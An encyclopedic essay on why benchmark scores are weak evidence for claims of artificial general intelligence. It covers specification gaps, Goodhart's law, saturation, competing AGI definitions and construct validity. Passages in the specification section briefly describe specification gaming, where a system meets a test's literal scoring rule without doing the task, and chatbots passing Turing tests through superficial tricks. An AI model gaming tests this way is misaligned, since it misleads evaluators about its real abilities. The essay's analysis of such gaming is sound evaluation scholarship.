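# Judging claims of artificial general intelligence from benchmark scores: specification problems and other pitfalls

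## What a benchmark is and how a score becomes a claim about general intelligence

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare artificial intelligence systems. There are benchmarks for recognising objects in photographs, answering examination questions and repairing software, among other tasks. Some readers take a high score as evidence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning human-level ability across a very wide range of tasks, though definitions differ. The strength of that evidence depends on what the test contains, how the system was tested, and whether the result carries over to other tasks.

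MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), for example, consists of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt writes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that technology chief executives now cite their company's MMLU score to shareholders. A score of 90 percent means only that the system picked the option in the answer key on about 12,600 questions. But a shareholder may well conclude that the system understands language, or that it knows what a graduate knows and is most of the way to general intelligence.

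### The parts of a benchmark

In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) apply the theory of psychological testing to machine learning. They say a classical benchmark has four parts: a problem that defines what the system must predict, a dataset split into training and evaluation portions, a metric, and a public leaderboard. In MMLU, the problem is to pick the correct option, the evaluation data are the questions and their answer key, and the metric is the share of answers that match the key. The split between training and evaluation data has blurred because language models train on large parts of the internet and outside evaluators cannot tell which questions a model has already seen.

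Two further parts matter when people draw conclusions about intelligence. One is the harness, the software around a model during a test: the prompts, the tools, the memory and the handling of long conversations. Even on a multiple-choice test, the harness determines how the question is worded and how a program extracts a letter from the model's reply, so the same model can get different scores with different harnesses. The other is the human baseline, the human performance that analysts compare with the system's score. A system that scores 90 percent falls short of specialists who average 95 percent but far exceeds specialists who average 60 percent.

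### The specification gap

Benchmark designers start with an ability they care about and end with a list of questions and a marking rule. The difference between the two is the specification gap, and a distinction from AI safety research helps to analyse it. A 2018 post by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini of DeepMind, announced in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (Vika, 2018), sorted safety problems into specification, robustness and assurance. Within specification, it distinguished what designers want (the ideal specification), what they write down (the design specification) and what the system actually does (the revealed specification). *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) gives the example of a robot that has to move a mug. Its designers want the mug in its new place soon, with nothing broken, but they write down a formula that penalises slowness, a wrong location and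 coming too near other objects. The robot's behaviour may match neither the designers' wishes nor the formula.

These definitions are about the objectives designers train a system on, but they apply easily to tests. For a test, the ideal specification is the ability people want to measure, the design specification is the test as written, and the revealed specification is whatever behaviour earns points.

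ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, shows how far a test's rules can depart from the ability it is meant to measure. In its best-known contest, a system chose five of 1,000 categories for each photograph and was marked correct if the photograph's single label was among them. The organisers allowed five guesses because roughly a fifth of ImageNet's pictures have more than one plausible label. But Freiesleben and Zezulka show that this rule can give full marks to a worse set of guesses and none to a better one. For a picture of a miniature schnauzer, a system that guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" gets full marks. A system that guesses two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign gets nothing, although all five are plausible for a dog sitting in a street.

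A test can fail to match the ability it is meant to measure even when no system cheats. A worse problem is what researchers call specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the literal scoring rule without doing the task the rule was written for. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) compare it to a student who gets the right answers by copying another's homework, without learning the material. Better questions bring the test closer to the ability, but they do little about copying, which an examiner finds only by looking at how the student produced the answers.

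### From a score to a claim

Freiesleben and Zezulka put the logic of the matter in one line:

$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

M(F) stands for the measured scores of a set of models F, I for the conclusion someone wants to draw, and A for the extra assumptions without which the conclusion does not follow. The most modest conclusion is that a system would do about as well on fresh questions of the same kind. In symbols, the score yields an average error over the evaluation data,

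$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D_e|}\sum_{(x_i,y_i)\in D_e} \ell(f(x_i), y_i),$$

where f is the model, each x is a question with correct answer y, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. The quantity of interest is the expected error R(f) over the whole population of such questions. The average is a good estimate of it if the evaluation questions are independent of the model, if they are independent random draws from that population, and if there are enough of them.

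MMLU has enough questions to keep sampling error small. With 14,042 independent questions, a score of 90 percent has a standard error of about a quarter of a percentage point. Chance in the choice of questions is therefore almost never the reason to doubt a headline score on a test of this size. An error bar beside the score covers only this sampling error, which is the smallest of the uncertainties.

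The road from "scored 90 percent" to "is generally intelligent" has more steps than this. In the order in which a careful judge would check them:

1. The claim has a definite content. Ben Recht, in argmin's *Benchmarking Culture*, describes evaluation as measuring how far a system's performance differs from expectations that someone has articulated. If nobody has said which abilities "general intelligence" takes in, and to what standard, no score can count against the claim.
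2. The test measures the ability meant. It may leave out part of that ability, or reward something else, such as recall in a test of reasoning.
3. The tasks and the answer key are sound. A wrong key fails correct answers, and a lax one passes bad answers.
4. The score would hold on new questions of the same kind. It may not, if the questions leaked into the training data or if developers tuned their system to this one test.
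5. The testing conditions fit the claim. A poor harness hides ability that the model has, while an elaborate one may supply ability of its own.
6. The system did the task, and did not find a way round it.
7. The comparison with people is fair, and the system's failures mean what they seem to mean. A baseline of hurried volunteers flatters the machine. A failure may come from a missing ability or from a trivial obstacle.
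8. The result carries over to work outside the test. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that most benchmarks use self-contained tasks with easily checked results, whereas tasks in real workplaces hang together with other tasks and their goals may shift along the way.
9. The separate results add up to generality. An average over fifty subjects can hide a complete failure in one of them.

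Freiesleben and Zezulka, following the psychometrician Michael Kane, compare such steps to the spans of a bridge. One failed span may bring down the inference, however solid the others are. If each of nine steps had an independent 90 percent chance of holding, all nine would hold about 39 percent of the time. The figure is only an illustration, because real steps are not independent and can be partly sound, but it shows why a claim can fail when no single step looks especially weak. A failed step leaves open whether the claim is true. If the answer key is wrong or the harness is poor, the system may well be more capable than its score suggests.

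### Goodhart's law and saturation

Competition for high scores can weaken the link between a system's benchmark score and its ability. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the law's original wording: a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". For benchmarks, the regularity is that able systems score well, and the pressure comes from developers who want high scores.

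Part of the effect needs no bad behaviour at all. Write a system's score as S = A + E, where A is the ability of interest and E is everything else that moves the score: luck, a lucky fit with the test's quirks, familiarity with its format. If A and E vary independently from system to system and both follow a bell curve, then a system that scores d points above average has an expected ability only

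$$d \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(A)}{\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(E)}$$

points above average. With equal variances, half of its lead is real. Anyone who picks the top scorer from a long list therefore picks partly for E. Deliberate effort makes this worse, since a developer can raise S by raising either term, and E is often the cheaper one.

Pressure to raise scores also saturates benchmarks, meaning that the top systems score so near the maximum that the test no longer tells them apart. MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, was used for some years to test new methods, but current ones reach about 99.87 percent and the field regards it as solved. Recent benchmarks saturate faster. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, leading models went from 23.3 percent to 80.3 percent in eight months, according to *The Automated Understudy*, an essay in the newsletter Notes from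 the Circus. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the test in July 2026, after roughly 30 percent of the tasks turned out to be broken. If only about 70 percent of the tasks were sound, a score of 80.3 percent must include at least about ten points from broken ones.

SWE-bench Pro may be an extreme case, but leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked. Harder replacements are difficult to make because someone has to know the right answers. Using one model to grade another is of limited help. By Hardt's account, when the model being graded is at least as good as its judge, even the best statistical correction for the judge's bias gains no more than doubling the number of human-made labels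 would.

### How general claims went away and came back

In 1950, Alan Turing judged the question of whether machines can think too vague to answer and replaced it with a game in which a machine tries to pass for a human in written conversation. Notes from the Circus stresses that Turing offered the game as a substitute and never claimed that it measured thinking. He gave up on the ideal specification and proposed a design specification.

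Researchers in the following decades were less careful. In 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert assigned a group of students to build a significant part of a visual system over one summer. Projects of this sort fell far short, funding shrank, and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a main sponsor, needed a way to tell whether the work it funded was making progress. In the late 1980s it turned to the Common Task Framework, in which competitors worked on a narrow problem with public training data and were scored on data they had not seen. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that on DARPA's first speech benchmark, in 1987, the most advanced AI of the day did no better than supposedly "dumb" statistical methods.

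Researchers adopted benchmarks partly to curb grand claims about intelligence, and for a long time they kept to narrow ones. The great success of that period was the ImageNet contest. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network, beat its competitors by about 11 percentage points and set off the deep learning boom. The contest's best error rate fell from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 3.57 percent in 2015.

A single language model can attempt almost any task that someone can put into words, so evaluators began to combine many tests into one score, and people again made claims about general ability, now based on these scores. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) object to such claims in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. Their title comes from a children's book in which Grover, a Muppet, visits a museum that supposedly holds everything in the world. After walking through rooms of particular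 things, such as carrots, he opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors. Raji and colleagues argue that any dataset, like the museum, holds only a limited set of specific things and cannot represent general ability.

Taken at full strength, the argument would seem to rule out school examinations too, since they are also finite. To the extent that examinations work for people, they work because teachers know a good deal about which abilities go together in people. Nobody has comparable knowledge of language models, so Freiesleben and Zezulka doubt that tests designed for humans can be applied to them directly. Raji and colleagues are best read as demanding that knowledge. A finite test could support a broad conclusion if someone had shown what else its scores predict.

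### The case for benchmarks

Hardt accepts all the usual complaints about benchmarks (narrow goals, gaming, overfitting, and poor transfer to the real world). He still thinks benchmarks have worked, in the sense that competition on leaderboards has been the main way machine learning advances. He is puzzled that they worked even though researchers broke the statistical rules from the start by publishing test sets they should have kept private.

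His answer is that accuracy scores change from one dataset to the next, even between similar ones, but the ranking of the models stays largely the same. For example, popular models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, as they do on ImageNet. Researchers also built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web data, making it as unlike ImageNet as they could. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

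This is a strong defence of using benchmarks to drive engineering progress. It gives much less support to claims of general intelligence, because those are claims about a level of ability, and a ranking only shows how systems compare with each other. The best of ten systems may be far below human ability or far above it. The stability of rankings is also no longer assured. Hardt warns that a weaker language model can outrank a better one if its training data happened to resemble the test more closely. Evaluators can reduce this distortion by giving every model the same task-specific practice before the test. Benchmarks that combine many tasks have another problem, which Hardt traces to voting theory. The more diverse the tasks, the more the overall ranking depends on irrelevant changes, so adding a few weak models to the table can reorder the ones at the top.

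## Pinning down what the claim says

People who disagree about whether a system is AGI often agree about what it can do and differ over what the term means. Mark Gubrud first used the term in a 1997 paper, for systems that rival the human brain and could replace human intelligence in nearly any operation. Shane Legg, unaware of that paper, coined it again in 2001 as a title for a book by Ben Goertzel, which put more weight on learning to solve unforeseen problems. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, gives this history. According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, AGI at first included physical jobs such as making coffee or fixing a car, then only what a person can do at a computer, and more recently only the "economically valuable" part of that.

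Scholars once had similar trouble with the word "probability". Joseph Chen (2026) recounts in *On the universal definition of intelligence* that they spent years attacking one another's definitions until the philosopher Rudolf Carnap noticed that they were defining two different things: how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, and how often something happens in the long run. Carnap judged a definition by its similarity to ordinary usage, exactness, fruitfulness for further research, and simplicity. Anyone judging a claim has to ask for exactness first, but exactness isn't enough. Defining intelligence as the time a person takes to run 100 metres would be perfectly exact but have nothing to do with intelligence.

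### Success in every possible environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, boiled a large number of informal definitions down to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned the phrase into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent, anything that chooses actions based on what it has observed so far. Each μ is an environment, such as a maze or a game of chess, which responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum, so an environment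 with a ten-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a twenty-bit description has a weight of about one in a million.

Some such weighting is unavoidable, because nobody can give equal weight to infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, after 2, 4, 6, 8, an intelligent person expects 10, although a more complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the breadth of the measure but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

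The formula gives higher scores to agents that do well in many environments. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it collects reward in one complex environment and almost nowhere else. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher.

Nobody can calculate the score, however. Finding K for an environment requires ruling out every shorter program, but some programs run forever, and there is no general method for identifying which ones will. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, therefore describe the measure as "only asymptotically computable". A practical test would run the agent in a finite sample of environments. Legg and Hutter accept this limitation and compare their definition to the mathematical definition of a random sequence, which is clear even though no finite set of checks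 can prove that a sequence is random.

Two further problems matter more when judging a claim of AGI. First, the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, up to a fixed number of bits. Legg and Hutter call that number small for reasonable languages, but an environment's weight depends exponentially on program length, so a difference of ten bits can change the weight about a thousandfold. Second, the formula provides no human score for comparison. Legg and Hutter do not know how well a person would do, and suggest that a person might not do especially well, since much of the brain is specialised for the human senses. Even a perfect estimate of Υ would therefore not show whether a system had reached human level.

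### Learning with little practice

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objects to measuring skill without also measuring the knowledge and experience used to acquire it, because developers can reach any level of skill at a task with unlimited training data or enough built-in knowledge. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, taking into account the range of tasks, how much they differ from what the system has already encountered, its prior knowledge and its experience. Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new card game, one after twenty rounds and the other after two million. They are equally skilled, but by this definition the first has shown more intelligence.

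To test this, an examiner needs tasks that are new to the system and a record of its prior knowledge and experience. Chollet's own attempt, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of puzzles in which the test-taker sees a few examples of coloured grids, works out the rule and produces the next grid. He designed it to need only knowledge close to what humans are born with. Ben Recht, in the Science News article, calls the test "so specific and weird" that nothing about it is general. Such a record is also hard to get for a language model, because outsiders can seldom inspect its training data. They can therefore measure what the model learned during a test much better than what it already knew.

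Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the successors to this test. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) quotes a different criterion he gave in 2024: AGI will be here when nobody can create any more benchmarks that are easy for humans and impossible for AI. Under this criterion, a claim that AGI has arrived is easy to refute, since one such benchmark is enough. Confirming the claim is much harder, because test designers may only have run out of ideas. The criterion also omits efficiency, so a system whose makers had developed each skill separately could meet it.

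### Doing people's work

OpenAI's 2018 definition of AGI concerns systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". If a system is tested on real jobs, the result will depend on whether "most" refers to hours, wages or the number of different tasks. It will also depend on the date, because the price of a task tends to fall when machines take it over, and the work that still commands high wages is increasingly what machines cannot do. Unless someone fixes the list of jobs in advance, the work a system must do to meet the definition will change as systems improve.

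A financial threshold can make the definition exact. According to press reports from December 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only once it had developed systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. An accountant could check that, but by Carnap's standards the definition has drifted far from ordinary usage. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Definition of AGI* that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

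In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed replacing the yes-or-no question of whether a system is AGI with levels. A "Competent" system performs as well as the median skilled adult on most tasks, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "Virtuoso" the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. Narrow and general systems are rated separately. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is a narrow Virtuoso, while the general systems of about 2024 reached only the lowest level, "Emerging AGI", as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel report in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Morris and colleagues want tasks with real-world value, judge a system by what it can do rather than how it does it, and do not require a body.

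The levels make the standard of performance much clearer but leave breadth almost as vague as before. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticise the simple split between narrow and general and propose five degrees of generality, but someone still has to specify the tasks.

### A profile of abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues define an AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as versatile and as proficient as those of a well-educated adult. They break this down into ten broad abilities using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists derived from over a century of test results. Each ability is worth up to ten points, and they count a total of 100 as AGI.

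| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---:|---:|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, which might be tested by asking it to recall an address the user mentioned earlier that day. Its total of 57 doesn't apply to later systems, which need their own scores. How to combine the parts into a total is a separate problem. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that the total can mislead, and recommend reporting the whole profile. Reynolds (2025) objects in *From Checklists to Clusters* that equal weights turn intelligence into a flat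 checklist, on which quick responses can make up for an inability to remember anything.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that using a list psychologists had already drawn up prevents anyone from quietly dropping the abilities a favoured system lacks. It also criticises the definition for leaving open whether it is enough for a system to succeed only when someone prompts it. The scoring is also less exact than the figures suggest, because Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks and give examples but provide no fixed dataset, and they expect different graders to arrive at different scores.

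The 2026 framework of Burnell and colleagues also covers ten faculties, though different ones. It includes attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking), and treats speed separately. Examiners would give a broad set of unpublished tasks, under the same conditions, to the system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. They would then work out what share of those adults the system beats in each faculty. A system might fall below the human median in at least one faculty, exceed it in all of them, or reach the 99th percentile in all of them. Burnell and colleagues set no pass mark for AGI, and urge further scrutiny even of a system with the last of these profiles. They report no scores because they consider existing benchmarks inadequate, especially for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition.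 When Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the framework in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, they also launched a public competition to build the missing tests.

The two frameworks differ on what counts as part of the system. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole product, including its built-in tools, and admit that this is like rating a person as more intelligent once they have a calculator. Hendrycks and colleagues regard some of the same aids as "capability contortions", in which a strength compensates for a missing ability. One of their examples is a model that rereads an enormous transcript instead of remembering.

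### One imagined system

Suppose a panel lists the tasks of ordinary office jobs, and a system does four-fifths of them better than 90 percent of experienced workers. The system keeps only what it writes in a notes file that its maker supplies from one session to the next. It needs 500 rounds of practice at a newly invented card game to play as well as people do after ten.

| Definition | Verdict | Reason |
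|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's, for computer work only | Pass | It outperforms people at most of the listed tasks |
| OpenAI's, for all paid work | Fail | If office tasks are 40 percent of all work, it covers only 32 percent |
| Levels of Morris and colleagues | "Expert" | It reaches the 90th percentile on most tasks, if office tasks are a fair sample |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Fail | With no points for memory storage, it cannot exceed 90 |
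| Burnell and colleagues, above the median in every faculty | Fail | The notes file may rescue memory, but learning is too weak |
| Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency | Below people | It needs fifty times as much practice |
| Legg and Hutter | None | The score has no human mark and nobody can compute it |

The company that made this system could claim to have achieved AGI, and its critics could deny it, without either side being wrong about the facts. More tests of office work would not settle the disagreement, because both sides already accept the results.

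### The exchange in Nature

In 2026 Chen and colleagues (unrelated to Joseph Chen's paper) argued in an essay in *Nature* that human-level intelligence is already here. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus published a short reply in the same journal. In the longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they say that Chen and colleagues rest much of their case on benchmark performance and count success in the Turing test as evidence. They think this confuses performance on particular tasks with intelligence. Benchmarks isolate narrow skills, developers train for them, and chatbots such as Eugene Goostman reportedly passed versions of the Turing test by exploiting superficial cues and gullible judges.

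Behaviour is nevertheless better evidence of intelligence than the critics allow. People judge one another's intelligence from what they say and do, so anyone who asks more of a machine needs a reason. Chollet's reason is that nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it and must have a general ability to learn, whereas a chess program may have got its skill from its programmers or from a huge amount of practice at chess alone.

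Quattrociocchi and colleagues go further and say that behaviour alone gives no information about whether the processes behind it support general intelligence. They cite pigeons that learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including photographs they hadn't seen before, without any flexible reasoning beyond that task. They also cite an experiment in which language models and humans rated the reliability of news sources. The models often reached the same verdicts as the humans, but when evidence was thin, the humans tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models stayed confident.

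Both cases show that agreement on one measure can hide a large difference. But the models' confidence is also behaviour, and a test that scored it would have revealed the difference. Likewise, an experimenter would show that the pigeons lack flexible reasoning by giving them another task. The examples are good reasons for wider and stranger tests, but they do not show that no behaviour could ever be enough. The critics also appeal to Legg and Hutter for the original standard of intelligence, which is entirely behavioural because its formula counts rewards and places no restriction on how the agent works inside.

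Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) by at most 0.66 percent over ten years, and studies from 2023 in which AI could reliably do only a small part of most jobs. The estimate is a forecast, and it would be about as low if a very capable system existed but firms were slow to adopt it. The studies concern systems that were several generations old by 2026.

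Sceptics and enthusiasts can each accuse the other of moving the goalposts. Sceptics face the accusation most often. The writer Pamela McCorduck observed that once a machine plays good checkers, a chorus of critics says that this isn't thinking. Quattrociocchi and colleagues instead accuse enthusiasts of weakening AGI to mean high benchmark scores or profitable work. Both complaints have some merit. The shift from any human task to valuable computer tasks did make the target easier. But economic definitions are not as recent as the complaint against enthusiasts suggests, since Gubrud's 1997 meaning already included usefulness in practical operations.

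Dropping a test because systems passed it by some shortcut is legitimate if the claim stays the same. For example, a test meant to show flexible learning can be replaced with a better test of it if the original turns out to reward memorised answers. Demanding a body or consciousness only after a system has passed changes the claim. Sceptics can use Chollet's argument to answer the charge of moving the goalposts only if they say beforehand which kind of learning, with how much practice, would change their minds. Enthusiasts have the same obligation. Benchmarks are relevant evidence if Chen and colleagues mean that current systems match a typical person on a wide range of written tasks, but a Turing test is very weak evidence if they mean that the systems learn new jobs as people do.

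### Whether to drop the term

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to stop treating AGI as the goal of the field. They name six traps, four of which directly affect measurement. Sharing a word creates an illusion of consensus. Vague goals encourage bad science, because researchers can look at their results first and then present a convenient interpretation as if they had set out to test it. Definitions that seem neutral contain choices about which abilities matter, as in their example of universal intelligence. The fourth trap, "generality debt", is the habit of calling a system general and putting off deciding what that means. It might mean that the system handles many tasks, tasks absent from training or many kinds of input, and the paper lists several other senses.

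The best answer is that a sharper definition can deal with most of these problems. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues grant that the levels proposed by Morris and colleagues partly provide one, but they argue that the term "AGI" has so much cultural weight that it will feed hype however carefully someone defines it. This is a strong argument about research goals. But someone who has to assess a company's announcement did not choose the goal, and refusing to discuss AGI would leave the announcement unexamined. The paper's first recommendation is to state goals much more specifically, and anyone judging a claim needs the same specificity. Any definition will still involve value judgments, such as giving speed the same ten points as reasoning, but a specific claim at least lets others see them and object.

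When a company says that its system X is AGI, a judge can ask whether it would sign a statement like this one: X, with the tools its maker ships and no human help, does at least 400 of 500 tasks as well as the median experienced worker in each. An independent panel finalizes the task list before testing. Fifty of the tasks follow rules that the panel invented after X's training ended. X gets the same instructions and practice on those as the human participants, and must succeed at at least forty. A company that means AGI in Chollet's sense would want more tasks with new rules, and one that means it in OpenAI's sense would weight the tasks by wages. Whatever numbers are chosen, they have to be written down before the test. With the numbers above, more than 100 failures overall, or more than ten on the tasks with new rules, would refute the claim.

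## Checking that the test measures the ability it is named after

In 2024 *Nature* reported in a headline that AI now beats humans at basic tasks. The evidence was a set of benchmarks with names such as "Reading Comprehension" and "Visual Commonsense Reasoning", which the designers chose to describe what they hoped to measure. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, a newsletter post about the headline, objects that a system can outperform people on a benchmark named after a general ability without being better than them at the ability itself.

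Psychologists use the term "construct" for an ability that nobody can observe directly, such as reasoning. Construct validity is the degree to which a test's scores reflect the construct.

### Building the case for a test

GSM8K is a widely used set of grade-school math word problems. In a typical problem, a baker might sell 12 loaves in the morning and half as many in the afternoon, at $3 each, and the system has to work out how much money she takes in. The scoring program compares the system's final number with the answer key.

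Checking that a test measures an ability starts with defining that ability. "Mathematical ability", for example, can mean one thing to a software engineer who wants to know how accurate a model will be in one application, and another to a cognitive scientist who wants to compare the model with human thinking (Branford and Kraft, 2026, *The Benchmark Trap*). Following a framework by Wallach and colleagues, Branford and Kraft want designers to settle on one definition first, because without it there is nothing to check the test against. GSM8K's designers chose informal reasoning over several steps with basic arithmetic.

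Designers then need tasks that require the ability and together cover it. The baker problem takes several steps, but a thousand problems like it would still leave out geometry and proof.

They also have to rule out other reasons a system might gain or lose points. A system may fail the baker problem because it misread the story or multiplied wrongly, or pass because it saw the problem in training or because "half as many" nearly always calls for the same operation. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring what Matters* that the makers of GSM8K gave their own model a calculator so that arithmetic slips would not count as failures of reasoning. They recommend building the calculator into the benchmark, so that every system gets the same help, and labelling each problem by how much reading and how much logic it demands.

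Finally, models that do well on one reasoning test should do well on others (convergent validity), and their scores should agree less closely with scores on tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). If a reasoning test ranks fifty models in the same order as a spelling test, it may be measuring something that affects both sets of scores, such as model size.

Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K to be generally valid for grade-school mathematics, but ask for more clarity when people extend the result to logical reasoning. A score that is good evidence of mathematical skill can be poor evidence of logical reasoning. For this reason, Freiesleben and Zezulka treat validity as a property of the conclusion someone draws from a test, not of the test itself.

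### How often designers make the case

Bean and colleagues also checked how common such arguments are. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189, and a language model cut those to 522. A team of 29 experts read the 522, kept 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models, and answered the same questions about each.

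Of the 445 papers, 78.2 percent define what they measure, but 47.8 percent of those definitions are contested. So about 37 percent of the benchmarks have a contested definition, another 22 percent have none, and about four in ten have one that most researchers would accept. Nearly half of the papers (46.6 percent) offer no evidence of construct validity, even though the reviewers could count an author's suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better. Only 35.2 percent compare the benchmark with others that measure something similar.

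These percentages are approximate, because two experts who separately reviewed a sample of 46 papers reached only moderate agreement (0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so the tests in a company's announcement may be better or worse than the average here. A benchmark can be valid even if its makers never argued that it was, but then anyone who relies on the score has to supply the argument.

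### Can any dataset stand for a general ability?

Raji and colleagues think that no such argument can succeed for "general" benchmarks. They discuss claims about a single broad skill, such as vision or language, rather than AGI. One of their cases is GLUE, a suite of English-language tasks presented as a test of general language understanding. Its designers gathered 30 proposals in an informal survey of colleagues and filtered them mainly on practical grounds such as licences and file formats. ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, a database of English words built for another purpose. Of its pictures, 45 percent came from the United States, compared with about 1 percent each from China and India. Yet in January 2021 Microsoft called a model's above-human score on SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, an important milestone toward general AI.

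They argue that every dataset is finite and reflects the time, place and viewpoint of the people who made it, while a general ability covers an open-ended range of situations. They also argue that designers chose the tasks because they were available, rather than basing them on a theory of the ability.

A benchmark isn't invalid just because it is finite, and neither is a school examination. A poll of a thousand people supports conclusions about millions because pollsters know who the voters are and can sample them at random. But nobody has a list of all the tasks that need language understanding, so nobody can sample those at random, and using whatever tasks are at hand is a poor substitute. The alternatives Raji and colleagues recommend also suggest that finiteness alone is not the problem, since they are all finite: systematically built test suites, adversarial tests (items written to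 trip a system up), and analysis of errors.

The objection is also stronger for some abilities than for others. Raji and colleagues grant that knowledge of a language is relatively self-contained and carries over from one kind of text to another, whereas knowledge of the world is open-ended. A few thousand well-chosen sentences might therefore show a lot about how a system handles negation in English, but it is hard to see what set of sentences could do the same for common sense.

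Raji and colleagues would reply that a broader dataset still can't represent everything. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks a large enough collection could, but most useful conclusions claim less than that. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a procedure for reaching such conclusions, in which a researcher states the conclusion, lists the conditions under which it would follow, collects evidence for and against each condition, and narrows the conclusion to what the evidence supports. Using several tests built in different ways, the researcher might conclude that a system "answers most questions that adults ask about everyday physical situations, in English". So the argument of Raji and colleagues refutes the inference from one dataset to general understanding, but not every inference to a broad ability. Even an incomplete dataset can also provide evidence against generality, by showing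 that a system cannot handle some ordinary kind of question.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2010 as a test of common sense, and its designers took unusual care to prevent systems from passing it with tricks. In the best-known item, a trophy doesn't fit in a brown suitcase "because it is too large", and the system has to decide whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase. Changing "large" to "small" switches the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. To answer correctly, a reader seems to need to know how objects fit into containers.

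Because every sentence has such a twin, a program that always picks the nearest noun gets one twin right and the other wrong, and so scores 50 percent. The designers also rejected items that word association would solve. A sentence about a racecar that passes a school bus because "it was going so fast" would be unsuitable, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), two of whom helped create the challenge, recount its history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. The creators believed that a system with the varied knowledge these items require would also know a great deal more.

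The only competition was held in 2016. Six systems entered, and the best scored 58 percent on the preliminary round of pronoun problems. By November 2019, a system had reached 90.1 percent on the standard set of 273 sentences. The successful systems used language models trained on enormous amounts of text. In one common method, a program replaces "it" with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase", and picks the version the model assigns a higher probability. Developers raised scores further by training the models on similar items, such as the more than 40,000 in WinoGrande, a crowdsourced collection.

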